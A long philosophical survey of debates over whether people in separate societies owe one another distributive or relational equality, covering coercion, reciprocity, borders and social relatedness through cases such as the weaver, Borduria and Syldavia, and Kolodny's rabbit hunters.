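States routinely use force to keep foreigners out, so Abizadeh argued that Blake can't appeal to coercion to limit equality to a state's members. If Blake's defenders repeat his reply that each kind of coercion needs its own justification, they must explain what is special about the coercion a state exercises over its members.

They could say that only domestic coercion profoundly affects people's lives, but people sell everything they own and risk drowning to get past a border. They could say instead that only domestic coercion operates through a system of law, but then a state would owe foreigners less because it treated them more lawlessly, which is the perverse result that Julius found in Nagel.

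Blake's answer was private law, which largely determines who has what. Abizadeh replied that border control does this too. Suppose a weaver in B earns 100 at home but could earn 200 in A. The guards who keep her out help determine her income as surely as the bailiffs who enforce her debts. One possible reply is that property law affects everything she has, while A's border closes off only one of the places where she might work. This is a real difference, though it matters less if A is the only other society.

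Abizadeh also pointed out that Blake argued only that coercion is sufficient to make relative shares matter, while statism requires that nothing else can. Blake told him privately that no other plausible ground exists. That might be true if the ground is coercion in general, but it is much harder to believe if the ground is private law in particular, because whatever makes private law important, such as its effect on people's prospects, may be present elsewhere.

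Miller gives the most thorough defence of borders in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, arguing that they do not coerce. He distinguishes coercion, which makes someone do a particular thing, from prevention, which stops her doing one thing and leaves her other options open. He concludes that border controls may restrict freedom but don't entitle foreigners to a democratic say. Abizadeh (2010) takes up three of Miller's examples in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*.

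In one example, Jane tells Peter that she won't come to dinner if he chooses the Thai restaurant. This doesn't coerce him. Abizadeh then changes the threat so that Jane will kill or imprison Peter if he goes there. Now she coerces him, though every other restaurant is still open to him. In another example, a landowner threatens to shoot anyone who lands on his remote Scottish island, or have them shot. Most people don't want to go there, but most people don't want to commit murder either, and a law against murder still has to come from a democratic process.

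Miller also described an obnoxious neighbour who keeps trying to get into someone's house. The householder owes him no democratic justification for shutting the door. Abizadeh agrees, but says democracy concerns how people make the law of trespass, not each use of it. The neighbour can vote on that law. The weaver in B can't vote on A's immigration law, so the example seems to support her case more than Miller's.

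Blake also gains little from Miller's distinction. He thinks an armed man infringes a woman's autonomy by closing one of fifty roads, so he can't easily say that a guarded border is harmless because there are other places to live.

### Valentini on coercion without a coercer

Some cross-border pressures do not involve border guards. Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011) gives the example of European and American farm subsidies, which damage the livelihoods of farmers in poorer countries. Another example is tax competition. When owners can move their capital abroad, a government that taxes it heavily loses investment, so it lowers the tax and has less to spend on justice at home. The government loses some of its freedom to decide even though nobody has threatened it.

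Valentini agrees with Blake and Nagel that justice exists to make coercion compatible with everyone's freedom. But she rejects their premise that the relevant coercion is the kind a state exercises through commands backed by sanctions. She calls this kind narrow coercion and accuses defenders of the premise of "a fetishism of state coercion". She points out that in Kant's political philosophy, people already restrict one another's freedom before any state exists and need a state to put this right, whereas Blake and Nagel treat the state as the only source of the problem.

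Her wider notion of interactional coercion covers any agent who foreseeably and avoidably makes another seriously less free than they would otherwise have been. A woman who locks her door without knowing that her flatmate has forgotten the keys does not coerce him, since she could not have foreseen that he would be locked out. Taking the last biscuit is not coercion either, because the loss is trivial. A company head who dismisses half the staff does coerce them and owes them reasons, though the failure of the business may be a good reason.

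Systemic coercion comes from a system of rules that enough people uphold, even if no one is in charge of it. The rules of world trade and finance may constrain B's members in this way. Valentini uses the two kinds of coercion to separate the cases where statist principles apply from those where cosmopolitan principles do. A state that interferes with another must justify this under principles of non-interference and justified intervention. Those who uphold a system of rules that constrains people across the world must justify it under principles of distributive justice.

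The best defence of the narrow definition is that it picks out something distinctive. Almost anything a large economy does will foreseeably constrain foreigners, and nobody ordinarily calls a farm subsidy coercion. Valentini acknowledges that she isn't describing ordinary usage. She wants to identify the restrictions on freedom that need justifying, and for that purpose it would be odd to include only those that come with threats. A harder problem for her is that a restriction can need justifying without needing an egalitarian justification, as her example of the company head shows. She requires equality of global rules because those with more wealth and bargaining power can shape everyone else's opportunities. Relative shares then matter because of the power they bring, which puts her close to relational equality.

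### Sangiovanni on reciprocity

Sangiovanni's "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007) begins its case against Blake with a thought experiment. A terrorist attack disables the police and army of a just state, along with anyone who might replace them. Crime rises and fewer people obey the law, but most still obey it and pay their taxes, and the state still provides its services. If equality depended on coercion, the rich would no longer have to care how much more they have than the poor, but Sangiovanni thought it obvious that they still should.

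A defender of Blake can reply that what people own after the attack reflects decades of enforced property law, which still needs justifying. This may be right for a few years, but the poor would seem to have the same complaint long afterwards, when most of the property had changed hands without anyone being forced.

Sangiovanni instead bases equality on cooperation among members of a state. By obeying the law, paying taxes and taking part in public life, they provide one another with basic collective goods, such as protection from violence and a stable system of property. A surgeon can turn her skill into a large income only because other people keep this system going. Sangiovanni thinks she owes them a fair return, which limits how much more than them she may have. In a passage that Abizadeh quotes, he says equality holds among those who "support and maintain the state's capacity" to provide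 these goods. This includes a foreigner who lives in the country and pays taxes there.

Brian Barry had also defended a form of reciprocity. Sangiovanni connects reciprocity to the goods people need to plan a life at all, so he can accept that the world economy is full of cooperation and still deny that it provides goods of this kind. Valentini set his view aside mainly because she wanted to explain justice through freedom alone, without a separate value of reciprocity, and because coercion could also explain when military intervention is just. These are reasons to prefer her project, but they don't show that his is mistaken.

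Abizadeh objects that Sangiovanni repeats the confusion between the loan and the ferry. Suppose A and B trade heavily but have no common court, so merchants from B regularly lose money when buyers in A break their contracts. Sangiovanni would treat the missing court as part of the reason that A's members and B's do not owe one another equality. Abizadeh thinks its absence may itself be an injustice, because nobody can keep the trade fair without some collective goods. He also cites Robert Goodin's objection that theories of cooperation for mutual advantage exclude people too ill or disabled to contribute. Sangiovanni would need a separate reason to include them.

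Conor Heaney (2016) accepts that reciprocity is what matters but denies that it occurs only within states. If he is right, equality may extend as far as reciprocity does. For example, an alliance that protects B from invasion seems to provide one of Sangiovanni's basic goods from outside B.

Reciprocity does not require equality between societies that share no such goods, even if one reaches the other by ship, buys its cloth or is much richer. Even if B's sailors help to sustain A's property by leaving A's coast alone, A's sailors do the same for B, so each side already has a return of the same kind. Reciprocity is therefore the most favourable of these theories for two societies that want to separate. Once they stop maintaining institutions together and have settled what they owe from the past, neither has a claim to an equal share of what the other produces.

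### What a guarded boundary must justify

Coercion theories are less favourable to separation than they first seem. Suppose that in case 2, A's members decide that they would rather not meet anyone from B, and station guards on the coast with orders to turn back every boat, by force if necessary. A and B have no trade, shared laws or shared officials, yet A now threatens B's members with violence under a rule it made without them. On Blake's principle, A owes them a justification, so closing the coast has not ended its relations with B.

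A boundary that both sides agreed to would be different, because each side could point to the other's consent. Two societies can also affect each other without any border policy. Abizadeh imagines two closed societies, one of which pollutes the other's lakes downstream. They don't interact socially, but the pollution may ruin lives. On a theory that makes justice depend on profound effects, this would be enough to give rise to demands of equality.

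Nagel and his defenders answer that a border can be justified by much less than equality, since the country doesn't ask would-be immigrants to accept its law. Valentini compares this with a highwayman, who doesn't claim to rob people in their own name but still has to justify robbing them. But Nagel did require border law to respect human rights, so the comparison shows only that a country must still justify its border to people whose allegiance it never claimed.

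Valentini reconstructs a better defence of the limited answer from Rawls and Blake. Like Rawls's example of the pastoral country, it appeals to self-determination. On this view, a society may control its border if it helps others that fall into severe deprivation. She rejects this defence for the actual world, where trade and common rules prevent any state from fully controlling its own economy. Her objection doesn't apply to A and B in case 2, which have always run their own affairs, so the argument from self-determination is most persuasive between separate societies like these.

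When Abizadeh wrote directly about borders, in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he concluded that foreigners must have a part in deciding border policy, not that borders require equal shares. He contrasts two ways of justifying coercion. Liberals ask whether a law takes everyone's interests into account as free and equal persons, which an enlightened autocrat's law might do. Democrats also require that those under the law take part in making it, on equal terms. A border regime threatens foreigners as well as citizens, so the democratic requirement covers both. He doesn't oppose boundaries as such. Ontario and Manitoba, for example, have one with an open entry policy that they control jointly through federal institutions.

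Some reply that democracy presupposes a bounded people who decide for themselves. Abizadeh answers that no vote could settle who belongs to the people, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. He is demanding equal standing. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, observes that by this argument it is no worse for Britain to keep out Bangladeshis than for Bangladesh to keep out Britons, which shows that the argument isn't about wealth.

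James thinks the demand is too broad and would limit it to people who are involuntarily and indefinitely subject to a state's coercion. Citizens normally fit this description. Whether B's members do is debatable, since the guards' threat is permanent but most members will never try to cross the border.

Equal standing is still a form of equality. *Cosmopolitanism and Social Equality* (Cossette-Lefebvre 2022), a thesis on relational equality across borders, counts any comparative claim as egalitarian, whether it concerns how much people have or how others treat and regard them. If A's members alone decide where B's members may go, and B's members can't do the same to them, the two groups don't stand as equals in that matter, even if the border guards are polite. A joint commission with an equal vote for each side would correct this, whether it opened the border, kept it shut in return for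 a payment, or kept it shut without one.

A guarded border therefore supports a claim to a say more directly than a claim to half the difference in wealth. The stronger claim becomes plausible when the border maintains that difference. A's members could then answer the weaver's complaint without paying anything, by letting her come and earn 200. If they refuse in order to protect their incomes, they must also justify to her the gap between her income and theirs. They can't justify it by saying that they have always been richer, or that she has enough, which Blake had already rejected as an answer to a poor citizen. They might reply that newcomers would overwhelm their institutions, but B's members could then reasonably ask why preserving those institutions should be entirely at their expense.

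### Verdicts on the five cases after the replies

As before, the table shows whether each position gives someone grounds to object to the gap between 200 and 100 when everybody has enough. Abizadeh did not defend a theory of his own, so his row gives the implications of the theories he examined.

| | 1. Unaware | 2. Aware but apart | 3. Trade | 4. Common rules | 5. A could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
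| Cohen and Sabel | No | No | No | Not to the gap as such, but B's members must have a hearing and some weight | No |
| Abizadeh | No | No, unless A keeps B's members out by force | Yes, if the trade is substantial | Yes | Perhaps, if A's law authorises force against B's members |
| Valentini | No | No | Only if the trade takes place under rules that seriously constrain B's members | Yes | No, though A's power may need a justification of another kind |
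| Sangiovanni | No | No | No | Yes, if members of both societies sustain the common body and it gives them basic collective goods | No |

Whether A coerces B's members in case 5 depends largely on the fleet's orders. Abizadeh holds that a standing force under orders to act against people coerces them even if the orders are secret, much as a hidden guard coerces a prisoner who hasn't yet tried the door. On this view, if A's admiral has orders to seize the harbour whenever B raises its tariffs, A coerces B's members even while the ships are at anchor. If he has no such orders, it does not, though A's government could quickly issue them.

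Valentini leaves room for a stricter verdict. She says her scheme is compatible with different accounts of freedom, including one on which a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes with him. On that account, A already restricts the freedom of B's members, whether or not it has given its admiral orders, and it owes them a justification for keeping a power they could not resist. If freedom is instead the absence of interference, A does not restrict their freedom until the ships sail.

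## 2001 to the 2020s: whether foreigners can stand to one another as equals or inferiors

The dispute that Blake and Nagel began was mostly about how much people in rich countries may keep. Beitz had by then started to look at how large gaps affect the people on either side of them. In *Does global inequality matter?*, Beitz (2001) put aside the claim that equality is valuable for its own sake and discussed four other objections to global inequality: it accompanies severe deprivation, humiliates people, weakens their control over their own lives and governments, and makes political procedures unfair.

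The objection about deprivation no longer applies once everyone has enough, as everyone in A and B does, but the other objections can still apply. For example, votes in the International Monetary Fund depend on how much money each country contributes, and the United States held just over 17 per cent of them when Nath (2011) wrote about such bodies in *Equal Standing in the Global Community*. In *Why Global Inequality Matters*, Kaya and Keba (2011) report Beitz's complaint that inequality gives some people's interests more weight in these decisions than their urgency deserves.

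The objection about humiliation is harder to establish. Beitz thought global economic conditions can make people feel "unworthy of respect". Kaya and Keba doubt that the world's poor measure themselves against the world's rich. In a 2005 Gallup survey they cite, 26 per cent of respondents named poverty and the gap between rich and poor as the most important global problem, but the answers don't show whether people were thinking of their own country or the whole world. Kaya and Keba also imagine a society where the poorest earn $100,000 a year and the richest earn $10 million. The poorest drive cheaper cars, but it is hard to see what is humiliating about their lives.

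This example shows that a gap in income need not humiliate anyone. It does not address what happens when the richest people base rules or customs on the gap. If those earning millions reserved the parks and the best schools for themselves, a neighbour earning $100,000 would have a complaint that did not come from envy.

### Miller on measures and comparisons

David Miller had already raised a similar doubt about comparisons between foreigners in *Against Global Egalitarianism* (2005). He accepted duties to respect human rights everywhere, not to exploit vulnerable communities, and to give every community the chance to govern itself and pursue justice at home. But he denied that justice requires equality among all persons. His main target was global equality of opportunity, the principle that equally talented and motivated people should have equal prospects wherever they are born.

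On this principle, a child in rural Mozambique should have the same prospects as the child of a Swiss bank executive. Miller thought it unreasonable to demand the same chance of running a Swiss bank, if only because the Mozambican child will speak less German, French or Italian. A chance of running a similar bank elsewhere should be enough. But then someone has to decide which opportunities count as similar. If one village has a football pitch and another has a tennis court, nobody need complain, because both are sports facilities. If one has a school and the other a church, most people will think the village with the school is better off, and even those who prefer the church will deny that either makes up for the lack of the other.

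Miller argued that people rely on a shared culture to judge who is better off overall, and that the world as a whole lacks one. If Icelanders have better schools and the Portuguese have better opportunities for leisure, he saw no neutral way to rank them. Global egalitarians can reply that people in France clearly have better opportunities than people in Niger. Miller agreed, but he thought that we can't learn from such extreme cases what equality would be, and that we may be troubled by Niger's poverty and not by the gap.

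The figures of 200 and 100 for A and B assume a common measure, which hides this difficulty. Miller's argument is less damaging to relational equality, because we can decide whether A's members rank above B's without comparing the value of schools and beaches. But manners raise a related problem. A low bow may be a courtesy in A and a sign of submission in B, so people may disagree about what treating someone as an equal involves. Nath answers that many states are just as culturally diverse, and few people conclude that their citizens cannot be equals.

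Miller also asked what it would take to keep opportunities equal between societies over time. Within a country, the government could tax away every inheritance and give each person the same sum on reaching adulthood. Whole societies have no such starting point, because people are born and grow up every day. If societies A and B started level and made their own policies for 30 years before anyone restored equality, everyone who came of age in the meantime would be ahead or behind. Miller concluded that only a central authority making nearly all important decisions could keep opportunities equal. This is a strong argument against exact equality but not against limiting the gap, since a limit could leave both societies a good deal of freedom.

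Miller was more sympathetic to equality of status, his name for relational equality. He granted that travel and communication may lead people to compare themselves with foreigners and feel degraded, but he thought equality of status matters mainly among people who are in daily contact and share a way of life. Rawls had suggested that people within one country form groups that don't compare themselves with one another, and Miller expected national borders to separate such groups even more sharply. Each society's members could then take pride in living up to their own standards.

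This may be true of a farmer who has never met a foreigner, but it isn't true of a migrant who cleans a foreigner's house. Nath adds that most citizens of a state never meet one another either, so requiring personal contact would limit equality to groups much smaller than a state. She also argues that people's own sense of who their equals are shouldn't decide the matter. Before the American Civil War, most black and white Americans did not regard one another as social and political equals, and hardly anyone now thinks this excused how whites treated blacks.

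Miller worried about global inequality mainly because it gives rich countries power over poor ones. A rich country can dictate the terms of its bargains with a poor one and narrow the poor one's choice of policies. He thought fair negotiation requires all sides to have roughly the same amount to lose if the talks fail. Countries limit the power of wealth at home through employment law and rules on political donations, but similar safeguards for the whole world are difficult to imagine. If they existed, he would see "nothing inherently reprehensible about global inequality".

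### Equal standing and the shared river

Nath shares Miller's concern with power but thinks foreigners can have claims to equal standing. In her 2011 article she first criticises Beitz's and Pogge's earlier arguments, which start from common institutions. She imagines two separate societies that discover they draw water from the same river. They agree on rules about pollution and dams but otherwise have nothing to do with each other. If any influential common rule brings the difference principle into force, the richer society owes the poorer one a share of wealth unrelated to the river. Beitz's threshold of interdependence would avoid this result, but Nath considers any threshold arbitrary unless its defenders explain why that kind of interaction creates that kind of duty.

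She asks instead how the gap affects the relations the rules have created. If both peoples regard the rules as fair and go on living separately, she sees no need to narrow the gap. Her answer would change if the richer society used its wealth to decide when the dams open, because the farmers downstream would then depend on people who don't have to listen to them.

Nath argues that people who belong without choice to an association with influential rules should have equal standing in it, which requires a real part in shaping the rules and access to the benefits the association produces. She compares this to marriage, where an outsider can't say how equal spouses must divide the chores but can see that a wife who depends on her husband for money may not be able to make her opinion count. To show inequality between countries, she compares a child from a middling family in the United States with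 one from a middling family in Peru. The American is more likely to reach a post that influences trade rules, and her purchases affect Peruvian producers far more than theirs affect Americans.

One could object that only states have official members, so only fellow citizens can claim equal standing. Nath replies that, on this view, slavery in the United States would have violated no claim to equality until the law recognised black people as citizens. Official membership cannot decide who is entitled to equality if denying people membership is one way of treating them as inferiors.

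### From the orchard to the slums

In a later chapter, Nath explains why the demand for relational equality arises. People often feel inferior without having a claim against anyone. A man whose friends are all better at sport may suffer from the comparison, but they don't owe him equality. Fellow citizens differ in two ways. The same laws and customs govern so much of their lives that they come to see themselves in relation to one another, so how they treat one another can mark some of them as inferior. They also cannot easily leave. Nath concludes that people owe one another relational equality when their lives are significantly and unavoidably connected by rules or norms that shape their relations.

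To show that foreigners can meet this description, she extends Blake's story of Borduria and Syldavia, two societies divided by a mountain. Some Syldavians cross the mountain, find a vast orchard and start tending a few neglected plots. Months later, some Bordurians tell them they are trespassing and must leave at once, or the authorities will come. Borduria then admits Syldavians only if they have visas.

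Over the following decades the two societies grow closer. Bordurian companies open sweatshops in Syldavia to make cheap goods for Bordurians. Some Syldavians move to Borduria, where they live in slums and do menial, sometimes dangerous work. They have no path to citizenship, and Borduria's public schools do not admit their children. Everybody gains, but the Bordurians gain much more. The Syldavians used to accept their way of life because they knew no other. Now they want what the Bordurians have and feel that they belong to an underclass they can hardly escape.

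The Syldavians clearly rank below the Bordurians by this point, although the two peoples have never shared a government. Blake could condemn much of what happens in the slums, because Borduria governs the migrants who live there. He would find it harder to object on behalf of a seamstress who stays in Syldavia and freely takes a factory job. On Nath's view, the seamstress's complaint is that the terms on which the two peoples deal with each other keep her in an inferior position.

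A Bordurian might answer that nobody had to open factories or hire migrants, so the Bordurians could presumably offer the relationship on their own terms or end it. Nath rejects this answer by returning to the orchard example.

### Whether retreat is neutral

Both groups who met in the orchard wanted the same land, and they could not both have it. Nath points out that the same was true of much else in Borduria, including empty summer houses and water from the forest streams. The Syldavians could have avoided a quarrel by going home, but the Bordurians would then have kept everything. In a shorter version of the argument on the blog *Featured Philosop-her*, Nath writes that "retreating is not neutral". Once two peoples know of each other and can claim the same things, what they do or fail to do will settle who gets them, so they can ask each other to justify the result.

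This claim is more general than Beitz's about natural resources, since it also covers houses and gardens that people made for themselves. Nath addresses the worry that it is too general with the example of a neighbour who admires one of her vintage bicycles and could easily steal it. She agrees that being in a position to make a competing claim doesn't give the neighbour a right to the bicycle. The owner must be able to justify the system of property under which the bicycle is hers, and if that system is just, that is enough to justify her ownership to the neighbour.

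Her reply works well within a country, where both women live under the same system. The Syldavians had no part in Borduria's system, which was not designed with them in mind, so showing that it is fair among Bordurians would not show that it is fair to them. The reply therefore supports Nath's view that Borduria owes them a further justification, but it leaves open what would count as one when no common system exists.

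Defenders of territorial rights argue that a state may exclude outsiders because it needs control of its land to protect its members' freedom or to let them govern themselves. Nath accepts that freedom and self-government matter, but she notes that even these philosophers limit how much land a state may claim, partly according to how the claim affects everyone else. She treats relational equality as one consideration among several and allows that a people's interest in governing itself could sometimes outweigh it.

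Others say that Bordurians owe the fruits of their cooperation only to one another, because foreigners merely respect their property. Nath compares the Bordurians to a rich citizen of a state that only enforces property rights. He might say that he and his poor neighbours have respected each other's property, and that he owes them nothing more. Most people who limit equality to the state would reject this excuse within a state, so she asks why they accept it between states.

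### What remains if the societies part again

Nath bases equality on two facts, which a separation would affect differently. The first is that the Bordurians and Syldavians are unavoidably linked, because each people knows of the other and could claim what the other holds. The second is that they now have a shared standing: they see themselves in relation to one another, and their treatment of each other can mark some of them as inferior. The link existed from their first meeting in the orchard, but the shared standing took decades to develop.

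If the factories closed and the migrants went home, the link would remain, because the mountain would still be passable and the Bordurians would still hold an orchard that Syldavians might want. Their shared standing would probably fade. The seamstress would remember the factory, and her children might grow up hearing about Bordurian houses, but after several generations without contact most Syldavians might rarely or never think of Bordurians. The demand to justify who holds what would therefore last longest.

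It is less clear what this surviving demand requires. Nath says that even when the two peoples have almost no contact, each person has a claim to whatever her equal standing requires, though this may be very little. A division of land that leads to hierarchy would be unjustified. But if the peoples live apart and no hierarchy follows, relational equality gives no reason to prefer an equal division to the existing one. Someone who thinks that the Syldavians deserve part of the orchard anyway needs another principle, such as Beitz's. Nath allows for this in her reply to a reader of her post, where she explains that relational equality is a part of distributive justice, which also includes fair shares.

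Taken strictly, her formula grounds the demand for equality in connections that are both significant and unavoidable. She admits that connections are not yet significant at first contact, but she holds that the demand applies from that moment. Perhaps the best reading is that people owe one another a justification once their connections are unavoidable, and that the significance of those connections determines how much it takes to treat one another as equals. On that reading, separation reduces what the demand requires but does not end it.

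For Nath, how one society ends its ties with another also matters. She imagines the Bordurians suddenly cancelling every factory contract and deporting every Syldavian worker because they openly regard Syldavian culture as backward. She thinks this would violate relational equality as much as anything they had done before, and compares them to a government that answers complaints about racially segregated schools by abolishing public schools. In the blog post she goes further and, without mentioning contempt, calls it unacceptable for the Bordurians to deal with unequal terms by cutting their ties.

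The judgement about contempt is easier to accept. If the Syldavians proposed the separation because they were tired of working for Bordurians, or both peoples agreed on it after a fair settlement, it need not involve treating anybody as inferior. If the Bordurians proposed it only to avoid paying better wages, then however polite they were, the Syldavians could complain that decades of their work had helped make Borduria rich and that nobody had consulted them about ending that work.

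### Non-domination between states

Nath's account applies most clearly where people deal with one another regularly. In case 5, A and B have no dealings, though A could seize B's harbour. Republicans in Philip Pettit's sense define freedom as the absence of domination, so they regard this as a central case. In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit applied the idea to states. He argued that peoples whose governments represent them should protect one another from domination by other states and by international bodies and companies. In his view, they should also help less fortunate peoples to obtain such governments and a place in the same order. In *Just Freedom* (2014), his test was whether peoples can talk straight to one another, as equals.

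B's ambassador fails this test if, with the fleet in mind, she praises a policy of A's that she thinks is foolish. A could promise never to attack, or write the promise into its own constitution, but its members could later change their minds. Several other states could do more by promising to defend B, provided none of them gained the same kind of power over it. Equal shares would help only if B could use the money to buy protection, and living apart would not help at all.

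Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in "What Is a Free State?" (2016), argued that globalisation makes it harder for states to be free on their own, so republicans should support international institutions. For example, tax competition, which Valentini also discusses, could stop B's government from raising the taxes its voters want even if A had no fleet and wished B well. A common tax rule would formally restrict both governments but give B's voters back that choice. On this argument, two societies connected by markets may need more common rules if each is to govern itself.

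Non-domination between states does not guarantee that individuals stand as equals. Syldavia could have strong allies and a respected seat in every international body while Syldavian cleaners in Borduria lived at the mercy of employers who could have them deported. Two states could also be equally secure while the citizens of one despised the citizens of the other. Relational equality among persons therefore requires more than these proposals do, although it is hard to see how B's members could be the equals of A's unless the proposals' requirements were met.

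### Relational equality as a global ideal

Other philosophers have since described relational equality as an ideal for the whole world. Ip (2016), in *Global Equality as a Relational Ideal*, holds that we have a duty to shape our relations with distant people so that they reflect everyone's status as an equal moral agent. His ideal requires that people's self-respect be secure, that nobody dominate anyone else, and that joint undertakings have fair terms. The last requirement applies only where people undertake something together, but one society can dominate another without a joint undertaking. Self-respect is in danger wherever people can rank or insult one another, so Ip's ideal covers the visitor from B who has to use the shabbier entrance at A's ports as well as the ambassador who can see the fleet.

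Gillian Brock, a political philosopher, also accepts the relational ideal. In *The Decent Life, Equality, Global Justice and the Role of the State*, Brock (2012) argues that better regulation will often do more for equality than redistribution, since people fail to stand as equals when others use unequal power over them. She gives the example of organisations in rich countries that recruit health workers from poor ones until a whole community has none left. Somewhat higher incomes would not protect that community, because a wealthy hospital could still outbid it for its nurses, but a rule about recruitment might. She adds that unequal access to water or nuclear technology can matter more than unequal incomes.

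Nath had noticed that a Syldavian who wants equal treatment may not know whom to ask for it, since no world government makes the rules. Heilinger (2020) instead discusses what privileged individuals should do about global injustice if they accept an ideal of relational equality among all human beings. A person in A can then act before any common institution exists, for instance by supporting a fairer treaty or refusing to buy from a company that mistreats B's weavers. But she can achieve only so much alone, and a weaver who depends on the conscience of foreign customers still has no power to make them act on it.

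A more basic objection is that relational egalitarians must be statists, because they value equality within relationships and the right kind of relationship exists only within states. Loidl, in *Revisiting the Scope-based Argument against Relational Egalitarianism*, answers that the features grounding the demand for equal relations are not unique to the state, whether those features are democratic reciprocity, cooperation or coercion. He concludes that the ideal is best understood as global in scope. This is a good answer to the statist, but it could mean that the ideal is global only because relations with those features now extend around the world. Two societies that gave up every such relation might then fall outside it.

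The philosopher Martin O'Neill avoids this result for any two peoples who have some contact. Kaya and Keba report his view that minimal interaction is enough to require social equality, and that the closeness of people's relations affects only how the requirement applies. They observe that such a view needs support from facts about human beings or moral values alone, which is hard to provide without controversial assumptions. Anderson's appeal to the equal moral worth of persons is an obvious candidate. Statists accept equal worth too, but O'Neill could answer that ranking people as inferior denies their equal worth if one deals with them at all. This is more plausible than the parallel claim that unequal incomes deny people's equal worth.

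### Standing in the five cases

This table shows whether, on each view, the members of A and B fail to stand to one another as equals, whereas earlier tables concerned the gap between 200 and 100. Everyone in both societies has enough, and either side may still stop the trade in case 3.

| | 1. Unaware | 2. Aware but apart | 3. Trade | 4. Common rules | 5. A could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
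| Miller | No | No | No, though A wrongs B if it exploits B's need for the trade | Only if A's wealth gives it control over the rules | Not in status, but A's power may threaten B's self-government |
| Nath | No | No, unless they stay apart in a way that treats B's members as inferiors | Only if the trade leaves B's members in an inferior position | Yes, if the gap costs B's members an equal say or a share in the benefits | Probably, since A can settle any dispute as it likes |
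| Pettit | No | No | Only if A can dictate the terms | Only if A controls the common body | Yes |
| Ip | No | No, unless their separation damages anyone's self-respect | Only if the terms are unfair or degrading | Only if the rules are unfair or degrading, or let A dominate B | Yes |

Miller and Nath disagree about case 2, though neither finds anyone ranked below anyone else. Miller holds that the two peoples have separate standards and no dispute with each other. Nath holds that the sailors' sightings already allow B's members to ask why A should have the better land, and that A's members cannot answer simply by staying at home.

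## 2014 to 2025: what makes people socially related

Miller and Nath disagree about case 2 because they differ over how much contact people must have before they can owe one another equality. Nath grounds the demand for equality in unavoidable connection, and she thinks a sighting from a ship is enough to create that connection. Few other relational egalitarians have said how much contact they would require. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Can Relational Egalitarians Supply Both an Account of Justice and an Account...*, observe that most of them take a community's membership for granted and then ask how its members should treat one another. But relational equality applies only to people who are socially related, so its scope depends on what counts as being socially related.

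Relational egalitarians usually see this limit as a strength, because it means they need not object to inequalities between, for example, the French of today and the French of the fourteenth century. The limit is less attractive when people benefit from a relation and then deliberately end it.

### Rabbit Hunters

In a 2014 article on equality and democracy, which Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen quote, the philosopher Niko Kolodny described a case in which several people in a state of nature work together to snare rabbits. Some of them run off with an unfair share and never meet the others again. Suppose there were ten hunters and forty rabbits, so that a fair share was four each. Four hunters take twenty-eight, or seven each, and leave two each for the other six.

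Kolodny agrees that this is unfair, since the thieves have more than the others because they gave the others' claims less weight than their own. But he finds no hierarchy, because the difference is not "woven into the fabric of ongoing social relations". A lord ranks above his servant because he gives orders that the servant obeys day after day. The thieves will never give their victims an order, and Kolodny adds that without further interaction the theft gives them no power or authority over anyone.

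Suppose that A and B were once a single society in which everyone had 150. One night the people who will become A take 50 from each person who will become B and sail away for good. Each member of A now has 200 and each member of B has 100. On Kolodny's account, A's members have robbed B's members and presumably owe them 50 each, but do not stand above them. The same would be true if A's members had taken 140 from each and left B's members with 10. A humanitarian would object to that, and so would a deontic egalitarian, since people caused this gap, unlike the one in Parfit's Divided World. Someone who cared only about relational equality would have nothing to object to once A's members had left for good.

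Kolodny cares about more than relational equality. According to Sharp's (2023) review of a later book of his, Kolodny thinks the claim not to be subordinated can't be reduced to claims that others respect our rights, improve our situation or refrain from dominating us. B's members can therefore claim the stolen 50 without showing that anyone ranks above them, but they have nobody to press that claim against.

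One can doubt two parts of Kolodny's verdict. The thieves stole while the hunters were still working together, and so treated their partners as people whose claims count for less. Nath makes a similar judgement about the Bordurians who deport Syldavian workers out of contempt. A relational egalitarian who cares about treatment, and not only lasting hierarchy, can condemn the way A left.

The claim about power is also hasty. The thieves have more food, so they may grow stronger and come back for the rest. If the others know this, they may hide their snares and post a guard every night, even though the thieves never return. Kolodny's verdict is right if the thieves cannot come back, but "never to encounter the others again" could also describe thieves who are able to come back and never do.

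### People on Venus

In a 2018 book, the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that two people are socially related only if each can affect the other and they can communicate and adjust their conduct to each other's. If there were people on Venus whom we could not affect, he argued, we would not be socially related to them, however well or badly they lived. If we exchanged messages with them, we might want to say that we were socially related, just as a woman in Europe is socially related to an American cousin she knows only through Facebook.

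Christian Schemmel, another relational egalitarian, put more weight on actual interaction. In a 2021 passage that Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen quote, he found it natural to think that existing patterns of "non-trivial" social interaction trigger the demand for equal relations, and that perhaps nothing else does. On his approach, two peoples who could talk but never do would not owe each other equal relations, though they might on Lippert-Rasmussen's conditions, which mention only what people can do.

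Both philosophers tie the ground of equality closely to contact, and Cossette-Lefebvre rejects this. He grants that equal and unequal relations exist only where people have some social connection, but he denies that duties arise only within such connections. He thinks equal relations make the world better, which gives people a reason to promote them and to oppose hierarchy anywhere. A caste system in B would therefore concern A's members even if they had no dealings with B. This would not mean that members of A and B must start relating to one another, since the members of each society could relate as equals at home.

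Lippert-Rasmussen also used his conditions to argue against relational egalitarianism. He argued that generations whose lives do not overlap have no social relations, so the theory cannot be a complete account of justice. *Relational Egalitarianism is Not about Egalitarian Relationships* (Blog of the APA, 2021) replies that people can stand in a social relation without having a relationship. An American citizen stands in a definite relation to a president she has never met, and most fellow citizens never meet one another, as Nath also pointed out.

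This is a good reply to anyone who requires personal contact, but the positive proposal in the post is weaker. The proposal is that equality is transitive, so if I am your equal and you are someone else's, I am that person's equal too. Chains of such relations could then connect us to people not yet born. Having equal rank may be transitive, but treating someone as an equal is not, since a man can respect his neighbour and despise his neighbour's friends. Chains also connect too many people. If A and B each traded with a third society that never mentioned one to the other, a chain would link them although neither knew the other existed.

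### Racist Nurse and four views

Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen sort possible accounts of social relatedness by two distinctions. On a moralised view, people are socially related if they can treat each other in ways that relational egalitarians object to, such as racism, domination, exploitation or paternalism. On a non-moralised view, they are socially related if they can interact in some morally neutral way, which Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen take to be communication. Either kind of view can be one-way, requiring only that one party can act this way toward the other, or two-way, requiring that both can.

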